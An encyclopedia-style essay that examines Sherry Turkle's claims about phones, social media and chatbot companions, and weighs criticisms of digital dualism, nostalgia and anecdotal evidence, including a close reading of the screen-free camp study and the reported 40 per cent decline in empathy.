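# Sherry Turkle and Her Critics: Technopanic, Nostalgia and "Digital Dualism"

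## What does Sherry Turkle say machines do to relationships?

Sherry Turkle (born 1948) is an American sociologist and clinical psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Since the late 1970s she has studied how people relate to computers and how this affects them. She argues that phones and social media have weakened face-to-face conversation, and that chatbots imitate care without feeling any. Her opponents accuse her of technopanic (more alarm about a new technology than the evidence supports), nostalgia, and "digital dualism", Nathan Jurgenson's name for treating the digital and the physical as separate realities, usually with the physical seen as more real.

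### Training and method

Turkle has a joint doctorate in sociology and personality psychology from Harvard and is a licensed clinical psychologist, according to her faculty page, MIT STS's *Sherry Turkle*. In an interview with Kane, DelViscio and colleagues (2026), *What happens when AI becomes your friend?*, she called herself a psychologist and an ethnographer, someone who studies people in their own surroundings. For four decades she has studied how computers change the way people think about themselves. She started with early personal computers, in *The Second Self* (1984), and went on to video games, talking toys, online games, social media and chatbots.

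Turkle's evidence comes mostly from long interviews and from watching people use the technology. Her *Parallel Lives* (1996), a chapter on online games, draws on interviews with and observation of more than 200 players around Boston. Sometimes the people she interviews change her research question. She began researching *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015) to find out why people would rather text than talk. Then a New Hampshire student named Cameron, speaking in a circle of eight as people looked down at their phones, told her that the texts were fine and the problem was what texting did to friends in the same room.

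Turkle reads single cases much as a clinician would, asking what a person gets from a habit and what it helps them avoid. In *The Flight from Conversation*, the chapter that sets out the book's argument, Turkle (2015) describes a student called Gretchen whose grades have collapsed over a quarrel with her roommate. The roommate is probably ten minutes' walk away, but Gretchen plans to apologise by online chat because doing it face to face would be "too emotional". A case like this can show from the inside how avoidance works, but it can't show how many students behave like Gretchen, which is where complaints about Turkle's method start.

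### From hope to alarm

Turkle at first viewed life online largely favourably. *Life on the Screen* (1995) came out of her research on MUDs, text-based games in which many people share a virtual world and play characters they create. In a paper on the same games, *Constructions and Reconstructions of Self in Virtual Reality*, Turkle saw "an unparalleled opportunity to play with one's identity". Players could be anonymous, and could be as close to or as far from their "real self" as they liked. But in *Cyberspace and Identity* (1999) she reported that joining an online community left some people feeling fragmented, while others felt relief or saw a chance for self-discovery.

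*Alone Together* (2011) is much darker. Its first half is about robots that simulate emotion, and its second is about life on phones and social networks. In AlterNet's *Alone Together* (2013), an excerpt from the book, a 21-year-old student has given up phone calls for texting, Twitter and Facebook walls because "I learn what I need to know". Turkle's essay "The Flight from Conversation", published in the *New York Times* in April 2012, took the argument to a much larger readership. She recalled that people used to walk the Cape Cod dunes with their heads up, looking at the water and talking, and wrote that they now walked with their heads down, typing. A college teacher who blogs as mleddy quoted the passage in *Sherry Turkle on the flight from conversation* (2012) and recognised his own college's corridors in it, full of silent students staring at devices.

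The Attic's profile *The Woman Who Says 'No' to Screens* says Turkle "bought all the hype — at first", which partly explains why her view changed between 1995 and 2011. The technology had also changed. MUD players sat down at a computer to meet other people. By 2011 people carried their devices everywhere, including to dinner, and some of the new machines had no person at the other end. Turkle does seem to have reversed herself on one point. In the 1990s she saw performing a self online as an experiment, and often a freeing one, but in the 2015 chapter she sees it as a burden. Her colleague Sharon, who is 34, spends so much effort on seeming witty and invulnerable to her followers that she has lost track of what is performance and what isn't.

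### The first claim: phones thin out talk between people

Turkle's claim about conversation between people has two parts that are easy to confuse. The first is displacement, in which mediated contact replaces time spent face to face. The second is that phones spoil the face-to-face time that remains. Turkle argues both, but her most vivid material concerns the second. Students described to her a "rule of three" at meals, which requires checking that at least three people at the table have their heads up before looking down at a phone. The conversation continues as people join and leave it, and everyone keeps it light because anyone may drop out.

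Turkle's argument rests on a distinction between conversation and "mere connection", which she explains in her 2012 essay *The Flight from Conversation*. Texts, emails and posts let people edit, delete and choose their moment, so they can keep others "not too close, not too far, just right". She calls this the Goldilocks effect. Conversation happens in real time and nobody controls it, which frightens people but, on her account, also teaches them patience and how to see things from someone else's point of view. Small "sips" of connection are enough for passing on information or saying "I love you", but in her view they don't add up to knowing another person.

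Turkle also argues that people who reach for a device whenever they are alone never learn to be alone. Such people, she says, turn to others to support a fragile sense of self, using their friends as "spare parts" instead of seeing them as they are. In her view, constant contact therefore worsens the loneliness it is meant to end. The argument is broadly psychoanalytic and hard to test directly.

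Turkle relies on other people's studies for the wider pattern. She writes that a phone on the table, even one switched off, changes what people talk about, and that two people with a phone nearby feel less connected than two people without one. She cites a 40 per cent fall in markers of empathy among college students over twenty years, most of it in the second decade. In one experiment, pairs of college-aged friends communicated in person, by video, by audio and by instant message; they bonded most in person and least by instant message. Clifford Nass, a Stanford psychologist, compared highly connected young women with others who spent less time online, and found that the highly connected women were worse at identifying feelings, including their own.

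Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. The friends experiment compares ways of talking, so it provides little evidence about the effects of years of texting. Nass found an association that could run in either direction, since young women who find company difficult may go online more. The fall in empathy scores as phones spread could have several causes.

Turkle thinks the damage can be reversed. She repeatedly says in the chapter that "conversation cures," and she borrows Nass's comparison of emotional capacity to a muscle that weakens without use and recovers with exercise.

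### The second claim: machines invite attachment to something that cannot care

Turkle's concern with machines that people relate to without another person involved is older than chatbots. Before *Reclaiming Conversation*, she had spent a decade studying what she calls relational artifacts, objects that appear to care or to need care. She studied the Tamagotchi, a digital pet in a plastic egg that its owner has to feed and clean up after, then Furbies, robot dogs, and Paro, a robotic baby seal meant as company for old people.

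Turkle's argument starts from the claim that people become attached to whatever they look after and come to believe that it cares for them in return. As she writes in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, her preface to the book's tenth-anniversary edition, "We nurture what we love, but we love what we nurture." She distinguishes this from naming a car, where the owner projects a personality onto an object that does nothing to invite it. Relational artifacts, by contrast, "demand to be treated as sentient and caring", she writes in her 2026 book (quoted in The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy*).

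Then people accept the simulation as enough. In 2012 Turkle described a case that haunted her, in which an older woman in a care home talked to the seal robot about the loss of her child. The robot seemed to look into her eyes and follow what she said, and the woman was comforted. Onlookers found this amazing. Turkle asked why anyone would talk about such a loss to a machine that has no experience of life or grief, and whether people had stopped trusting one another to be there. She does not deny that the woman was comforted, but she objects that the comfort depends on the robot only seeming to understand, and that it excuses relatives and staff from being there themselves. By 2015 she was writing that a "robotic moment" had arrived because people had become willing to take machines as companions, whether or not the machines were any good.

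Knowing how a chatbot works does little to stop people from being drawn in by it. James Gleick's review of Turkle's 2026 book, *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* (2026), recalls ELIZA, the MIT program of the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions. Its inventor's secretary knew exactly how it worked and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. So (2026), in *How Computers Reprogrammed Our Inner Lives*, describes a test Turkle made on herself, in which her research associate fed Turkle's memoir into ChatGPT and told it to play her mother, Harriet, who died in 1968. The replies were sentimental and full of clichés, but Turkle could not take her eyes off the screen and kept asking questions, including why her mother had left her father.

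In the last step of Turkle's argument, people begin to judge each other by the standard of the machine. A chatbot is always available and never bored or hurt, so friends and partners begin to seem inadequate by comparison. Users "start to be disappointed with people when they don't behave like chatbots", Turkle said on a *New York Times* podcast in October 2026, which MIT News excerpted in *Is It a Relationship if No One's on the Other Side?*. This step has the largest consequences and most needs outside evidence, because it predicts that people who use companions will treat other people differently afterwards.

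Much of the dispute is about what empathy is. Turkle defines it as putting yourself in someone's place, caring that you are there, and committing to stay. A chatbot has no body, takes no risk and has no stake in how things turn out, so by this definition it can only pretend to empathize. Turkle reports making this point to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in 2023, using psychotherapy as the example. Schmidt answered that a chatbot would have access to every paper on anxiety and would know everything the great therapists had said about depression. That is a good answer if therapy is mostly the delivery of knowledge, but a chatbot's knowledge hardly matters if therapy depends on being heard by someone who can also suffer. Trials in which companion apps make lonely people feel better therefore don't settle this part of the argument, although they are highly relevant to what Turkle says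 happens next.

### "Artificial Intimacy" and the chatbots of 2026

*Artificial Intimacy: Who We Become When We Talk to Machines* came out on 29 September 2026. Turkle uses "artificial intimacy" to mean the closeness people feel towards a machine that simulates care. The book covers childhood, adolescence, love, work and death, and examines what people fail to learn at each stage when they turn to a chatbot instead of another person. The publisher's summary on MIT STS's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) makes the very strong causal claim that such machines are to blame for a generation "more alienated, depressed, and lonely than ever before".

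Turkle's sharpest complaint is that chatbots call themselves "I." "Using the first person is the original sin of chatbots," she told Laine Perfas (2026), in *My chatbot is my boyfriend. What's the harm?*. The word implies a self that could care, and on Turkle's account people are biologically disposed to respond as if there were one. She said that after the best conversation of your life, the chatbot does not care whether you cook pasta or kill yourself.

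Turkle describes social media as the "gateway drug" to chatbots. She argues that it taught people to turn to a screen when they were sad or bored and got them used to thinner exchanges, so talking to a chatbot was only a small further step. This connects her two claims, since in her account people first talked to each other, then to each other through machines, and now to the machines. That sequence is plausible, but it doesn't establish whether heavy users of social media are the people who become attached to chatbots.

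Turkle calls it a myth that a shy person can practise on a chatbot and then go and talk to people, as defenders of companion apps often claim. She told *Wired* that she hears this claim in every serious interview. Once someone is "bathing in the warm soup of total acceptance", as quoted in MIT News' *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*, the practice becomes an end in itself. She also expects harm to build up slowly. Connect Speakers Bureau's *The Human Cost Of Talking To Machines*, an account of one of her talks, reports her warning that the first three weeks may be a poor guide to how a chatbot shapes someone over time. That is a fair caution about short trials, though it also makes her prediction harder to refute.

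### What she recommends

On phones, Turkle is not the opponent of technology that critics often describe. "My argument is not anti-technology. It's pro-conversation," she wrote in 2015, and her proposals were modest. She suggested that families keep the kitchen, the dining room and the car free of devices, and that managers follow casual Fridays with "conversational Thursdays". She approved of a mother who made her 13-year-old phone his grandparents if he wanted to cancel dinner, so that he would hear that the chicken was already in the oven. He rarely cancelled after that. She also took up an inventor's idea for a phone designed to let people finish a task and then put it down, whereas existing phones were designed to keep people using them for as long as possible.

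At that time she rejected talk of addiction, arguing that an addict has to give up the drug while a vulnerable person can learn to be less vulnerable. But in the anniversary preface she says that people now "live as addicts", ready to swap social media for chatbots. Her remedies there are still mostly domestic and local (phone-free rooms, family dinners, parks, libraries, teen centres), though she also recommends less time on social media.

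She is much stricter about machines as friends. Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) lists things AI can do, such as cleaning a house, driving a car or helping to read a CT scan, and reports that Turkle would firmly object to AI as a friend. According to the speakers' agency, she advises companies not to make products that pretend to be a person. In response to the argument that there are too few therapists and carers, she told Laine Perfas that the shortage is a political choice by governments and firms that cut money for therapy and social work while they pay for data centres.

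## Does Turkle wrongly treat life online as less real?

Turkle's case against phones depends on a contrast between talking face to face and connecting through a screen. Nathan Jurgenson, a sociologist who writes about social media, thinks this contrast comes from a mistaken picture of life online. In 2010, as a graduate student at the University of Maryland, he and PJ Rey founded Cyborgology, a blog about technology and society. Turkle soon became its favourite opponent. That year a contributor complained about her "false dichotomy between the digital and material worlds" on The Society Pages, the sociology site that hosts the blog. Looking back in 2018, a contributor thought Cyborgology had probably given more attention to *Alone Together* than to any other publication, except perhaps Donna Haraway's "Cyborg Manifesto", the source of the blog's idea that people have never been separate from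 their technology.

### One reality or two?

Jurgenson coined "digital dualism" in a February 2011 post on The Society Pages. He thinks it is a mistake to call the digital world "virtual" and the physical one "real", because the two keep shaping each other. A Facebook profile reflects whom its owner knows and what they do offline, and people change what they do offline with the profile in mind. In his view, people live in a single reality made of atoms and bits, rather than crossing between two worlds as characters do in the film *The Matrix*. He calls this "augmented reality", though he doesn't mean headsets.

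He finds the same complaint in *Alone Together* and in books by Nicholas Carr, Evgeny Morozov, Jaron Lanier and others. They complain that people are giving up rich face-to-face contact for something trivial on Facebook. He traces this to a belief that online and offline are separate worlds, which makes time spent in one look like time taken from the other. He adds that research shows the opposite, that people who use social media also meet more offline.

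The argument is weak where it moves from "two worlds" to "trade-off". Someone can accept that there is only one reality and still recognize that time is limited. Whether texting replaces visits depends on how people spend their time, not on any theory of reality.

In "The IRL Fetish" (internet slang for "in real life"), a 2012 essay in the magazine *The New Inquiry*, Jurgenson also criticized the motives of people who praise logging off. He explained on a podcast to Finley (2013), in *The noisiest of our preoccupations blended states and documentary vision*, that they wrongly think their time away from screens is really offline, and that they use their taste for it to put other people down. He took the idea from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who had pointed out that an age supposedly silent about sex talked about it all the time. Jurgenson saw the same thing in the newspaper columns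 that appeared every week by people who had gone a day without a phone. Weiß (2012), in *Der IRL-Fetisch*, quoted Jurgenson's imitation of this attitude: "I am real. I am the thoughtful human. You are the automaton."

The charge against Turkle in particular has two parts. The first is that the life she mourns, such as the solitary walk or the long talk with friends, is still common, and people value it more than ever. The second is that this life isn't offline, because people still carry what they know and expect from the internet when they put the phone away.

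### The four positions

Critics objected that nobody really believes in two sealed worlds. In October 2012, again on The Society Pages, Jurgenson answered by separating four views.

| Position | How many realities? | Same properties? | Do digital and physical interact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong digital dualism | Two | No | No |
| Mild digital dualism | Two | No | Yes |
| Mild augmented reality | One | No | Yes |
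| Strong augmented reality | One | Yes | The question doesn't arise |

Jurgenson holds the third view. He regards strong dualism as largely a straw man and says that strong augmented reality is rare. Turkle is his best-known example of a mild dualist, because her phrase "second self" implies two selves, even if they can influence each other. In research, he thinks, mild dualists leave room for moments when one self separates from the other, and they are more likely to study Facebook by looking only at Facebook. The second habit doesn't fit Turkle well, since much of her later material is about how phones affect people at dinner tables. Jurgenson also concedes that in the best case a mild dualist and a mild augmentationist would ask similar questions, reach similar conclusions and disagree only about words.

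Turkle's vocabulary often fits the label "digital dualist", but she has also resisted the idea that the virtual is unreal. In *A Conversation with Sherry Turkle*, Nolan and Turkle (2012) discuss her early worry about people "getting stuck in simulated worlds", and in a forum reply, *Sherry Turkle responds to group*, Turkle (2010) was most excited when the virtual connected directly with "the physical real". Yet Wortzel's *Screening Our Lives* describes a 1997 talk in Chicago in which she preferred to say "rest of life" instead of "real life", because the usual phrase implies that virtual life has no reality of its own. In Jenkins's (2011) *Does This Technology Serve Human Purposes?*, she described people's lives with these technologies as "enmeshed", a word her critics later used themselves. She also told Jenkins about a reunion of her fifth-grade class from Brooklyn, which she called "a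 profound gift" and which could never have happened without Facebook.

So Turkle talks like a mild dualist, but her argument depends on life online and life offline affecting each other. Taylor Dotson, a colleague of one of the Cyborgology writers, made this point in a comment under the 2011 post. If Turkle's main claim is that habits people learn on their devices change how they behave away from them, she can't think of the two as separate worlds.

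Turkle does not appear to have answered Jurgenson by name, but she told Jenkins that much of the reaction to *Alone Together* treated her as though she had told the world to "unplug", when she thought nobody would give up these devices. Watters (2015), who writes about education technology, noticed that people in that field reacted worse to Turkle's books than to those of male critics, and often seemed to "put words in her mouth".

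### Dupes and suburbs

David Banks, who also wrote for the blog Cyborgology, responded there to Turkle's *New York Times* essay within days of its publication in April 2012. He agreed with Jurgenson that there is no second self on a Facebook profile. People may flatter themselves or lie there, he argued, but they do the same with clothes, bumper stickers and greeting cards, so anyone who finds Facebook shallow should judge those by the same standard.

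Banks added that in Turkle's account, people understand their technology only when they refuse to use it and are otherwise "sociotechnical dopes". He pointed out that users constantly test and adapt what designers give them. They delete posts selectively, open several accounts, and sometimes build new platforms.

Banks also thought Turkle was looking for causes in the wrong place. He agreed that meaningful relationships are scarce in Western societies, but suggested that children who are always on Facebook may be there because they live in a suburb where nobody can meet anyone without a car. He wanted critics to look for antisocial technologies of every kind, including non-digital ones such as the gated community. Jurgenson similarly told Finley that many people can't put the phone down because an employer expects an answer at any hour, and that calling them addicts blames the individual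 for a problem of labour conditions.

The complaint that Turkle treats people as dupes is only half fair. The students who explained the "rule of three" to her knew what they were doing at dinner, and she told Jenkins that the people she interviews are unhappy with their habits and "genuinely searching for new ways of living with new technology". The complaint about causes is stronger. Jenkins asked her whether the anxiety she describes might come from divorce and families moving apart, and whether social media might be a sensible response. She answered that one "recognizes and respects" a parent who keeps up with a distant child online, and that she worried about other cases, such as parents who can't bear an eight-year-old to be without a phone. Her answer separates good uses from bad ones, but it doesn't explain why parents became so anxious.

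### A walk on Cape Cod

Jurgenson applied both parts of his charge to Turkle's walk on the dunes. In "The IRL Fetish" he claimed that she "watched the waves with Facebook in mind", and that the walk became material for her column just as other people's walks become status updates. He told Finley that she had experienced the walk as "not Facebook".

Jurgenson had no way of knowing what was in Turkle's mind. *The Artist's Lens* (2012), a commentary on his essay, suggests more simply that she may have been planning to write about the walk. Writers and artists stored up experience for later use long before social media. A weaker version of Jurgenson's claim still holds. Because so many walkers now look down at their phones, Turkle noticed that they used to hold their heads up, so phones did give the memory its meaning. But this explains only how she came to value the walk. Her complaint was about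 the other walkers, and it would be just as strong or weak if she had thought about Facebook the whole way.

Banks was blunter, saying he would "gladly live in a world" of distracted Cape Cod tourists if the same tools let disadvantaged groups organise across distances. That is a judgement about priorities, and Turkle could accept it without retracting anything she says about the tourists.

### A video call between people who are far apart

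The video call is a harder case for her. In *Fear of Screens*, his attack on *Reclaiming Conversation*, Jurgenson argues that she reduces closeness to geography. (He was a researcher at Snapchat by then, so his employer had an interest in the matter, though the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.) He says people can also be close by paying attention to each other, feeling for each other or desiring each other, all of which can happen at a distance. Two people in the same room may be ignoring each other, while two people on a video call see each other's faces, respond to each other's bodies and are apart only in location.

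His best example comes from Turkle's book. He says she approves of the scripted chat that Starbucks urges its staff to have with customers, and he finds it perverse to call that exchange real and in person while calling an intimate video call virtual and distant. He also objects to her sentence "We turn to our phones instead of each other", which he says she writes "as though our phones do not contain each other".

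Turkle has given a reason for preferring presence beyond people simply being in the same place. When Raman (2016) asked her about this kind of contact in *Talking about Talk*, she described children who spend a weekend with their grandparents. They watch meals being made, get to know the rhythms and smells of the house, and see their grandparents growing frail. Skype calls, however frequent, lose all this, because people tend to use technology for something specific and skip "the boring bits". She is claiming that two ways of being together have different properties, which Jurgenson's own position, mild augmented reality, allows. The experiment she cites on bonding between friends also fits a scale of better and worse channels more easily than it fits two separate worlds.

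Turkle, however, is comparing a call with a visit. A family that can't travel may have no contact without the call, and in that case her remark to Jenkins about distant parents shows that she agrees with Jurgenson. He mostly objects to her habit of calling one kind of contact the real one. He seems right about that, because a grandmother on a screen is still a grandmother, and Turkle can say everything she wants to say about smells and frailty without the word "real".

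*Fear of Screens* also criticizes her idea of an authentic self. Turkle writes that social media "encourages performance", and compares keeping up a Facebook self to telling very small lies over time. Jurgenson replies that people perform whatever they do, and cites the sociologist Erving Goffman and the philosopher Judith Butler among those who have argued that a self exists only through performance. In the 1990s, Turkle thought playing with identity could be liberating, and she would have agreed with much of this. Her later worry that people are exhausted by their own performance could still be justified, though, because performing may be more tiring in some settings than in others.

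### Carr: a blurred line is still a line

Nicholas Carr, author of *The Shallows* (2010), a book on how the internet affects thinking, replied to Jurgenson twice. In *The line between offline and online* (2012), on his blog Rough Type, he accepted that online and offline life are blurring but denied that this makes the difference a fiction. Oil and vinegar, he argued, don't disappear when they are whisked into a dressing. He was also unimpressed by the claim that people now savour disconnection as never before. A thirsty man, he wrote, enjoys a glass of water more than other people do, but that doesn't mean thirst is good for him.

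Jurgenson replied in the comments that he had never denied the difference, and quoted his essay's statement that "the digital and physical are not the same". He said he wasn't applauding, either. He also admitted that the essay was partly a provocation, with sweeping statements and little evidence, and that he wasn't sure he fully agreed with it. But he stood by the claim that people were doing more offline, mentioning vinyl records, camping and meeting face to face. Carr thought this was true only of a few hipsters.

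In his second reply, *Digital dualism denialism* (2013), Carr said he couldn't imagine anyone disagreeing that life is both digital and physical. He argued that the critics Jurgenson lists worry about how the two mesh, and that most of their criticism would be pointless if the online and the offline were entirely separate. Since nobody holds either extreme position, the remaining dispute is whether the digital and the physical are two "worlds" or one "reality", and Carr found those words too vague to base an argument on. He granted that people who boast about logging off are tiresome, but objected that Jurgenson uses them to dismiss everybody else who feels a conflict between life on and off the screen, most of whom aren't posing.

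Jurgenson replied the next day. He said he had described the extreme positions in order to rule out straw men, and he regretted writing in 2011 that online and offline were "increasingly" enmeshed, since he thinks they always were. He said the real disagreement is over whether time online comes at the expense of time offline. He also declined to take people's feelings at face value. He thinks modern people are anxious about being authentic, and that inventing a "virtual" world lets them feel real by staying out of it. Banks, in *Always Already Augmented* (2013), agreed with Carr that the separateness of online and offline matters, but said nobody at Cyborgology had ever claimed that digital dualism meant believing in "completely isolated worlds".

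Carr then asked for specific citations of recent critics who had said that online and offline were zero-sum, and pointed out that his own book barely mentions social media. Jurgenson gave no page references in that exchange, but he later quoted a sentence from *Reclaiming Conversation*, about turning to phones instead of each other, that is a fair example of a zero-sum claim. That sentence is about attention, however, and not about whether online and offline are separate realities.

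By then Tyler Bickford had also criticized Jurgenson from the other direction, arguing that "augmented reality" is itself dualist because it begins with a reality and then adds something to it. In *Responding to Bickford on Digital Dualism* (2013), Jurgenson conceded that nothing is purely digital or purely physical, and offered to drop "augmented reality" if it could only be read Bickford's way. A week later he admitted that Carr had always been right to call the terms unclear. Carr therefore has the stronger theoretical case. Once both sides agree that the digital and the physical differ and interact, calling Turkle a dualist reveals very little about what she believes, and the dispute over displacement has to be argued from evidence.

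### Sacasas and the charge of nostalgia

Critics accuse Turkle of nostalgia on two grounds. Dave Cormier (2012), responding to her *New York Times* essay, accused her of looking back to "an imaginary past" of long, meaningful conversations. Jurgenson argues that the past was never unmediated. In a passage quoted in NetFamilyNews' *So we're all becoming cyborgs, Dr. Turkle*, he writes of people "fetishizing the offline as something more real to be nostalgic for".

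Michael Sacasas, then a graduate student, gave the best reply to the second version on his blog, The Frailest Thing. He cheerfully admitted to being an "Arcadian", W. H. Auden's term for someone who looks to the past for what is good, and he shared Jurgenson's dislike of smugness about logging off. But he distinguished two things that Jurgenson conflates, the concept of being offline and the way of life it describes. The concept could only appear once people could be online, but before then there was already "a form of life that we can retrospectively label as offline". People who lived it can compare it with the present and miss it.

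Sacasas also saw a tension between the two halves of Jurgenson's charge. If the internet is now part of every walk and dinner, then the older kind of walk, which nobody would post about, can't also be flourishing. People may have lost that kind of walk even if they are taking more walks than ever.

Jurgenson answered that the two halves conflict only for someone who already thinks like a dualist. The critics he had in mind were recommending short breaks from the phone in 2012, which could not bring back life before the web. Language, books and buildings had always shaped that earlier life. He would have no quarrel over ontology with a critic who liked books but not the web, so long as the critic admitted to preferring one "flavor" of mediation to another. He also suggested calling what had happened a "change" instead of a "loss". Sacasas accepted that "change" was more neutral, but observed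 that deciding what is better or worse requires a standard of value, which neutral words don't supply.

That concession about books is nearly all Turkle needs to defend her preference for talk. She can prefer it to texting as a way for people to reach each other, and give her reasons, without claiming that talk is unmediated.

Cormier's version is harder to dismiss, because a past can have existed without being as good as people remember. When Raman asked Turkle how much of her argument was a generation's nostalgia, she said, "Yes of course, I am nostalgic, about empathy." She also recommended that families go back to watching television together. As a girl she had watched the Ed Sullivan Show with her grandparents in Brooklyn, and had learned their politics and prejudices from what they said about it. This memory counts against the accusation that she hates screens. It also shows how selective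 memory can be, since Raman had sat through plenty of evenings when nobody in front of the television spoke. Finding out whether people talked more, or understood each other better, before smartphones requires more evidence than one person's happy memories.

### Does the charge carry over to chatbots?

Jurgenson wrote these essays against critics of phones and social media, so applying them to chatbots is an inference, not his own argument. Most of what he says doesn't apply to chatbots, because his case against Turkle depends on there being people at the other end of the phone. He asks critics to remember that the digital is made of "real people with real politics, histories, struggles", and when he defends the closeness of a video call, he means closeness between two such people. Turkle's complaint about a chatbot is that nobody is there. Someone might answer that human writing went into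 the chatbot and that people run the company behind it, but none of those people is listening to the user.

Her older work on robots shows that this complaint doesn't depend on dualism. The robot seal that comforted a bereaved woman was a physical object in the same room as her, so a crude digital dualist ought to prefer it to a text message from a friend. Turkle objects to it anyway because, as she says in Scientific American's *Social Technologies Are Making Us Less Social*, old people would be telling their life stories to something with "no idea what a life is or what a loss is". Her distinction is between talking to someone and talking to no one, and a person who agrees with all of *Fear of Screens* could make the same distinction.

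Some of the criticism still applies. A user's grief or affection is as real when a chatbot prompts it as when a friend does, and calling it fake would repeat the mistake Jurgenson objects to. Banks also raises good questions about whether Turkle sees users as dupes, and whether a lonely person's trouble began with the machine or with the place they live and the hours they work.

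## Is her case against phones built on anecdote and panic?

Turkle's critics doubt her evidence as well as her theory. Some say interviews can't show how common a problem is or what causes it. Jurgenson says she picks the studies that suit her. Others think she is repeating what people once said about the telephone.

### What can hundreds of interviews show?

The psychologist Tom Stafford made the complaint about anecdotes most bluntly in *Review of Sherry Turkle’s Alone Together* (2011). He retold Turkle's story of a young woman who talks to her grandmother on Skype for an hour a week. The woman secretly uses the hour to catch up on her email, and feels vaguely guilty. Stafford objected to the sweeping statements about how "we" now feel that Turkle bases on such stories. He argued that people wondered whether their friends in the pub were true friends long before Facebook, so a few unhappy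 relationships can't show that technology has made things worse. He also suspected that people told her outrageous things about wanting robot lovers because she was so ready to be shocked. He admitted that he skimmed everything between the introduction and the conclusion, so he is a better judge of her reasoning than of her evidence.

A student blogger made a similar complaint in *Turkle's Moralism*, a post for a course at the City University of New York. Turkle was sitting in a Paris café with her daughter when a schoolmate called to invite the girl to lunch in Boston. "Not possible, but how about Friday?" the daughter answered. Turkle asked her whether she would rather experience Paris without reminders of Boston. The blogger found the scene funny and ambiguous, and thought Turkle had immediately drawn a moral from it. The blogger added that a teenager touring Paris with her mother is hardly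 cut off from home anyway.

Turkle has been open about how personal her method is. Breen (2018), in *The Public Intellectual as Agent-Egoist*, quotes her 1995 note on method, in which "the researcher, her sensibilities and taste, constitute the principal instrument of investigation". Breen, who teaches at Boston College, objects that listeners then have to trust the storyteller, and that her evidence "always supports her perspective". But his article assesses only one talk, which she gave there in May 2016, and a single talk is weak evidence for a claim about what she always does.

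Turkle's defenders point to the number of people she has interviewed. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books called *Reclaiming Conversation* "wise and observant" and noted that it draws on hundreds of interviews since 2008, when students began to carry smartphones. Becky Hogge, reviewing *Artificial Intimacy* for the *Financial Times* in October 2026, wrote that Turkle "grounds her analysis in academic literature", a line her British publisher now uses in advertising.

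Long interviews can also catch things a survey would miss. A survey of how people spend their time would record the Skype call as an hour of family contact, and only the granddaughter could reveal that it wasn't. Surveys better show how common such habits are, and some support Turkle. The New York Review's critic cites a 2015 Pew survey of smartphone owners in which nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 said they used their phones to avoid the people around them. Turkle cites another Pew finding, that 89 per cent of adults had taken out a phone during their most recent social interaction. The habits she describes are common, but their effects are harder to establish.

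Interviews are even weaker evidence when a story has two plausible readings. Adam, a 36-year-old architect in *Reclaiming Conversation*, once calmed a quarrel with his girlfriend by texting her a photo of his feet in Crocs and socks, with a joke about her sexual passion. Face to face, he says, he would have panicked and tried to corner her into forgiving him. Turkle concludes that the text showed the Adam he wants to be instead of the real one. Another reader might conclude that texting gave an anxious man time to be kind, and nothing in the interview settles which reading is right.

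Turkle described to HuffPost how one case led her to a general claim. She had come across children who behaved like seven- and eight-year-olds, excluding each other and apparently unable to imagine what the others felt. At first she thought it was "a one-off thing", but the more she looked, the more she saw a "crisis of empathy" reaching into early adulthood. So broad a claim needs numbers to support it, and she took those from other people's studies.

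### Five days without screens

In "Fear of Screens", Jurgenson accuses Turkle of cherry-picking from research on phones and social media while suppressing its overall conclusion that the relationship between digital connection and sociability is complicated. His main example is a study of a summer camp. Discussing the study in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Turkle said that after only five days at a sleepaway camp without phones, "empathy levels come back up" because the campers talk to each other.

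*Five days at outdoor education camp without screens improves preteen skills* (Uhls, Michikyan and colleagues, 2014) compared two groups of sixth-graders, most of them 11 or 12 years old, from one public school in southern California. One group of 51 spent Monday to Friday at a nature camp that banned all screens, where they shared cabins, hiked and built emergency shelters. The other group, 54 children from the following year's class, went to school as usual.

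Both groups took two tests on Monday and again on Friday. In one, they saw 48 photographs of faces for two seconds each and had to say whether the person was happy, sad, angry or afraid. In the other, they watched short acted scenes with the words removed and wrote down what each character was feeling.

| Group | Errors on faces, Monday | Errors on faces, Friday | Video score, Monday | Video score, Friday |
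|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp | 14.02 | 9.41 | 26% | 31% |
| School | 12.24 | 9.81 | 28% | 28% |

The campers improved significantly more on both tests. Uhls and colleagues put the school group's smaller gain on the faces down to practice.

Neither test measures empathy as Turkle defines it, which includes caring about the other person and staying with them. A bully may be very good at telling when someone is frightened and still not care about them.

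Jarrett (2014), in *Did a five-day camp without digital devices really boost children's interpersonal skills?*, argued that the campers began the week behind and only caught up. That is true of the faces, where the two groups finished less than half an error apart, but less so of the videos, where the campers started two points behind and ended three ahead. Jarrett also exaggerates the starting gap on the faces by giving the school group's errors as nine instead of 12.24. His other objections are stronger. The researchers did not randomly assign the children to groups, and the campers took the first test straight after getting off the bus, when they may have been too excited to concentrate. By Friday, the children at school may have been tired.

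The study also has little to do with phones. Only 22 of the 51 campers owned one. On a normal school day they reported about 2.4 hours of television, 1.2 hours of video games and less than an hour of texting, so they mostly gave up television, which Turkle elsewhere recommends that families watch together.

The sociologist Jenny Davis went further than Jarrett. In a passage that Jurgenson quotes, she argues that the findings show "screens themselves have no effect on empathy", the opposite of what Turkle and the researchers report. The study doesn't support that claim either. The campers did improve more, but because camp changed the children's company, surroundings and screen use all at once, the study can't show whether screens had an effect. Uhls and colleagues admit that they can't separate the three, though they suspect that the extra time face to face mattered most. At best, a week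 at camp made these children slightly better at reading emotions. The study doesn't support Turkle's idea that they were recovering something their devices had taken away, because nobody had tested them before they had devices.

### The 40 per cent fall in empathy

Turkle's other favourite number comes from research by Sara Konrath and colleagues. Waytz and Gray write in *Does Online Technology Make Us More or Less Sociable?* that the team combined 72 samples of American college students, 13,737 people in all, who had rated their own empathy between 1979 and 2009. The scores fell over that time. Students at the end of the period appeared to have 40 per cent less empathy than those in 1979, according to Science Friday's *How Empathy Has Changed In The Face Of Tech*. The biggest falls came after 2000, in concern for others and in the ability to see things from their point of view.

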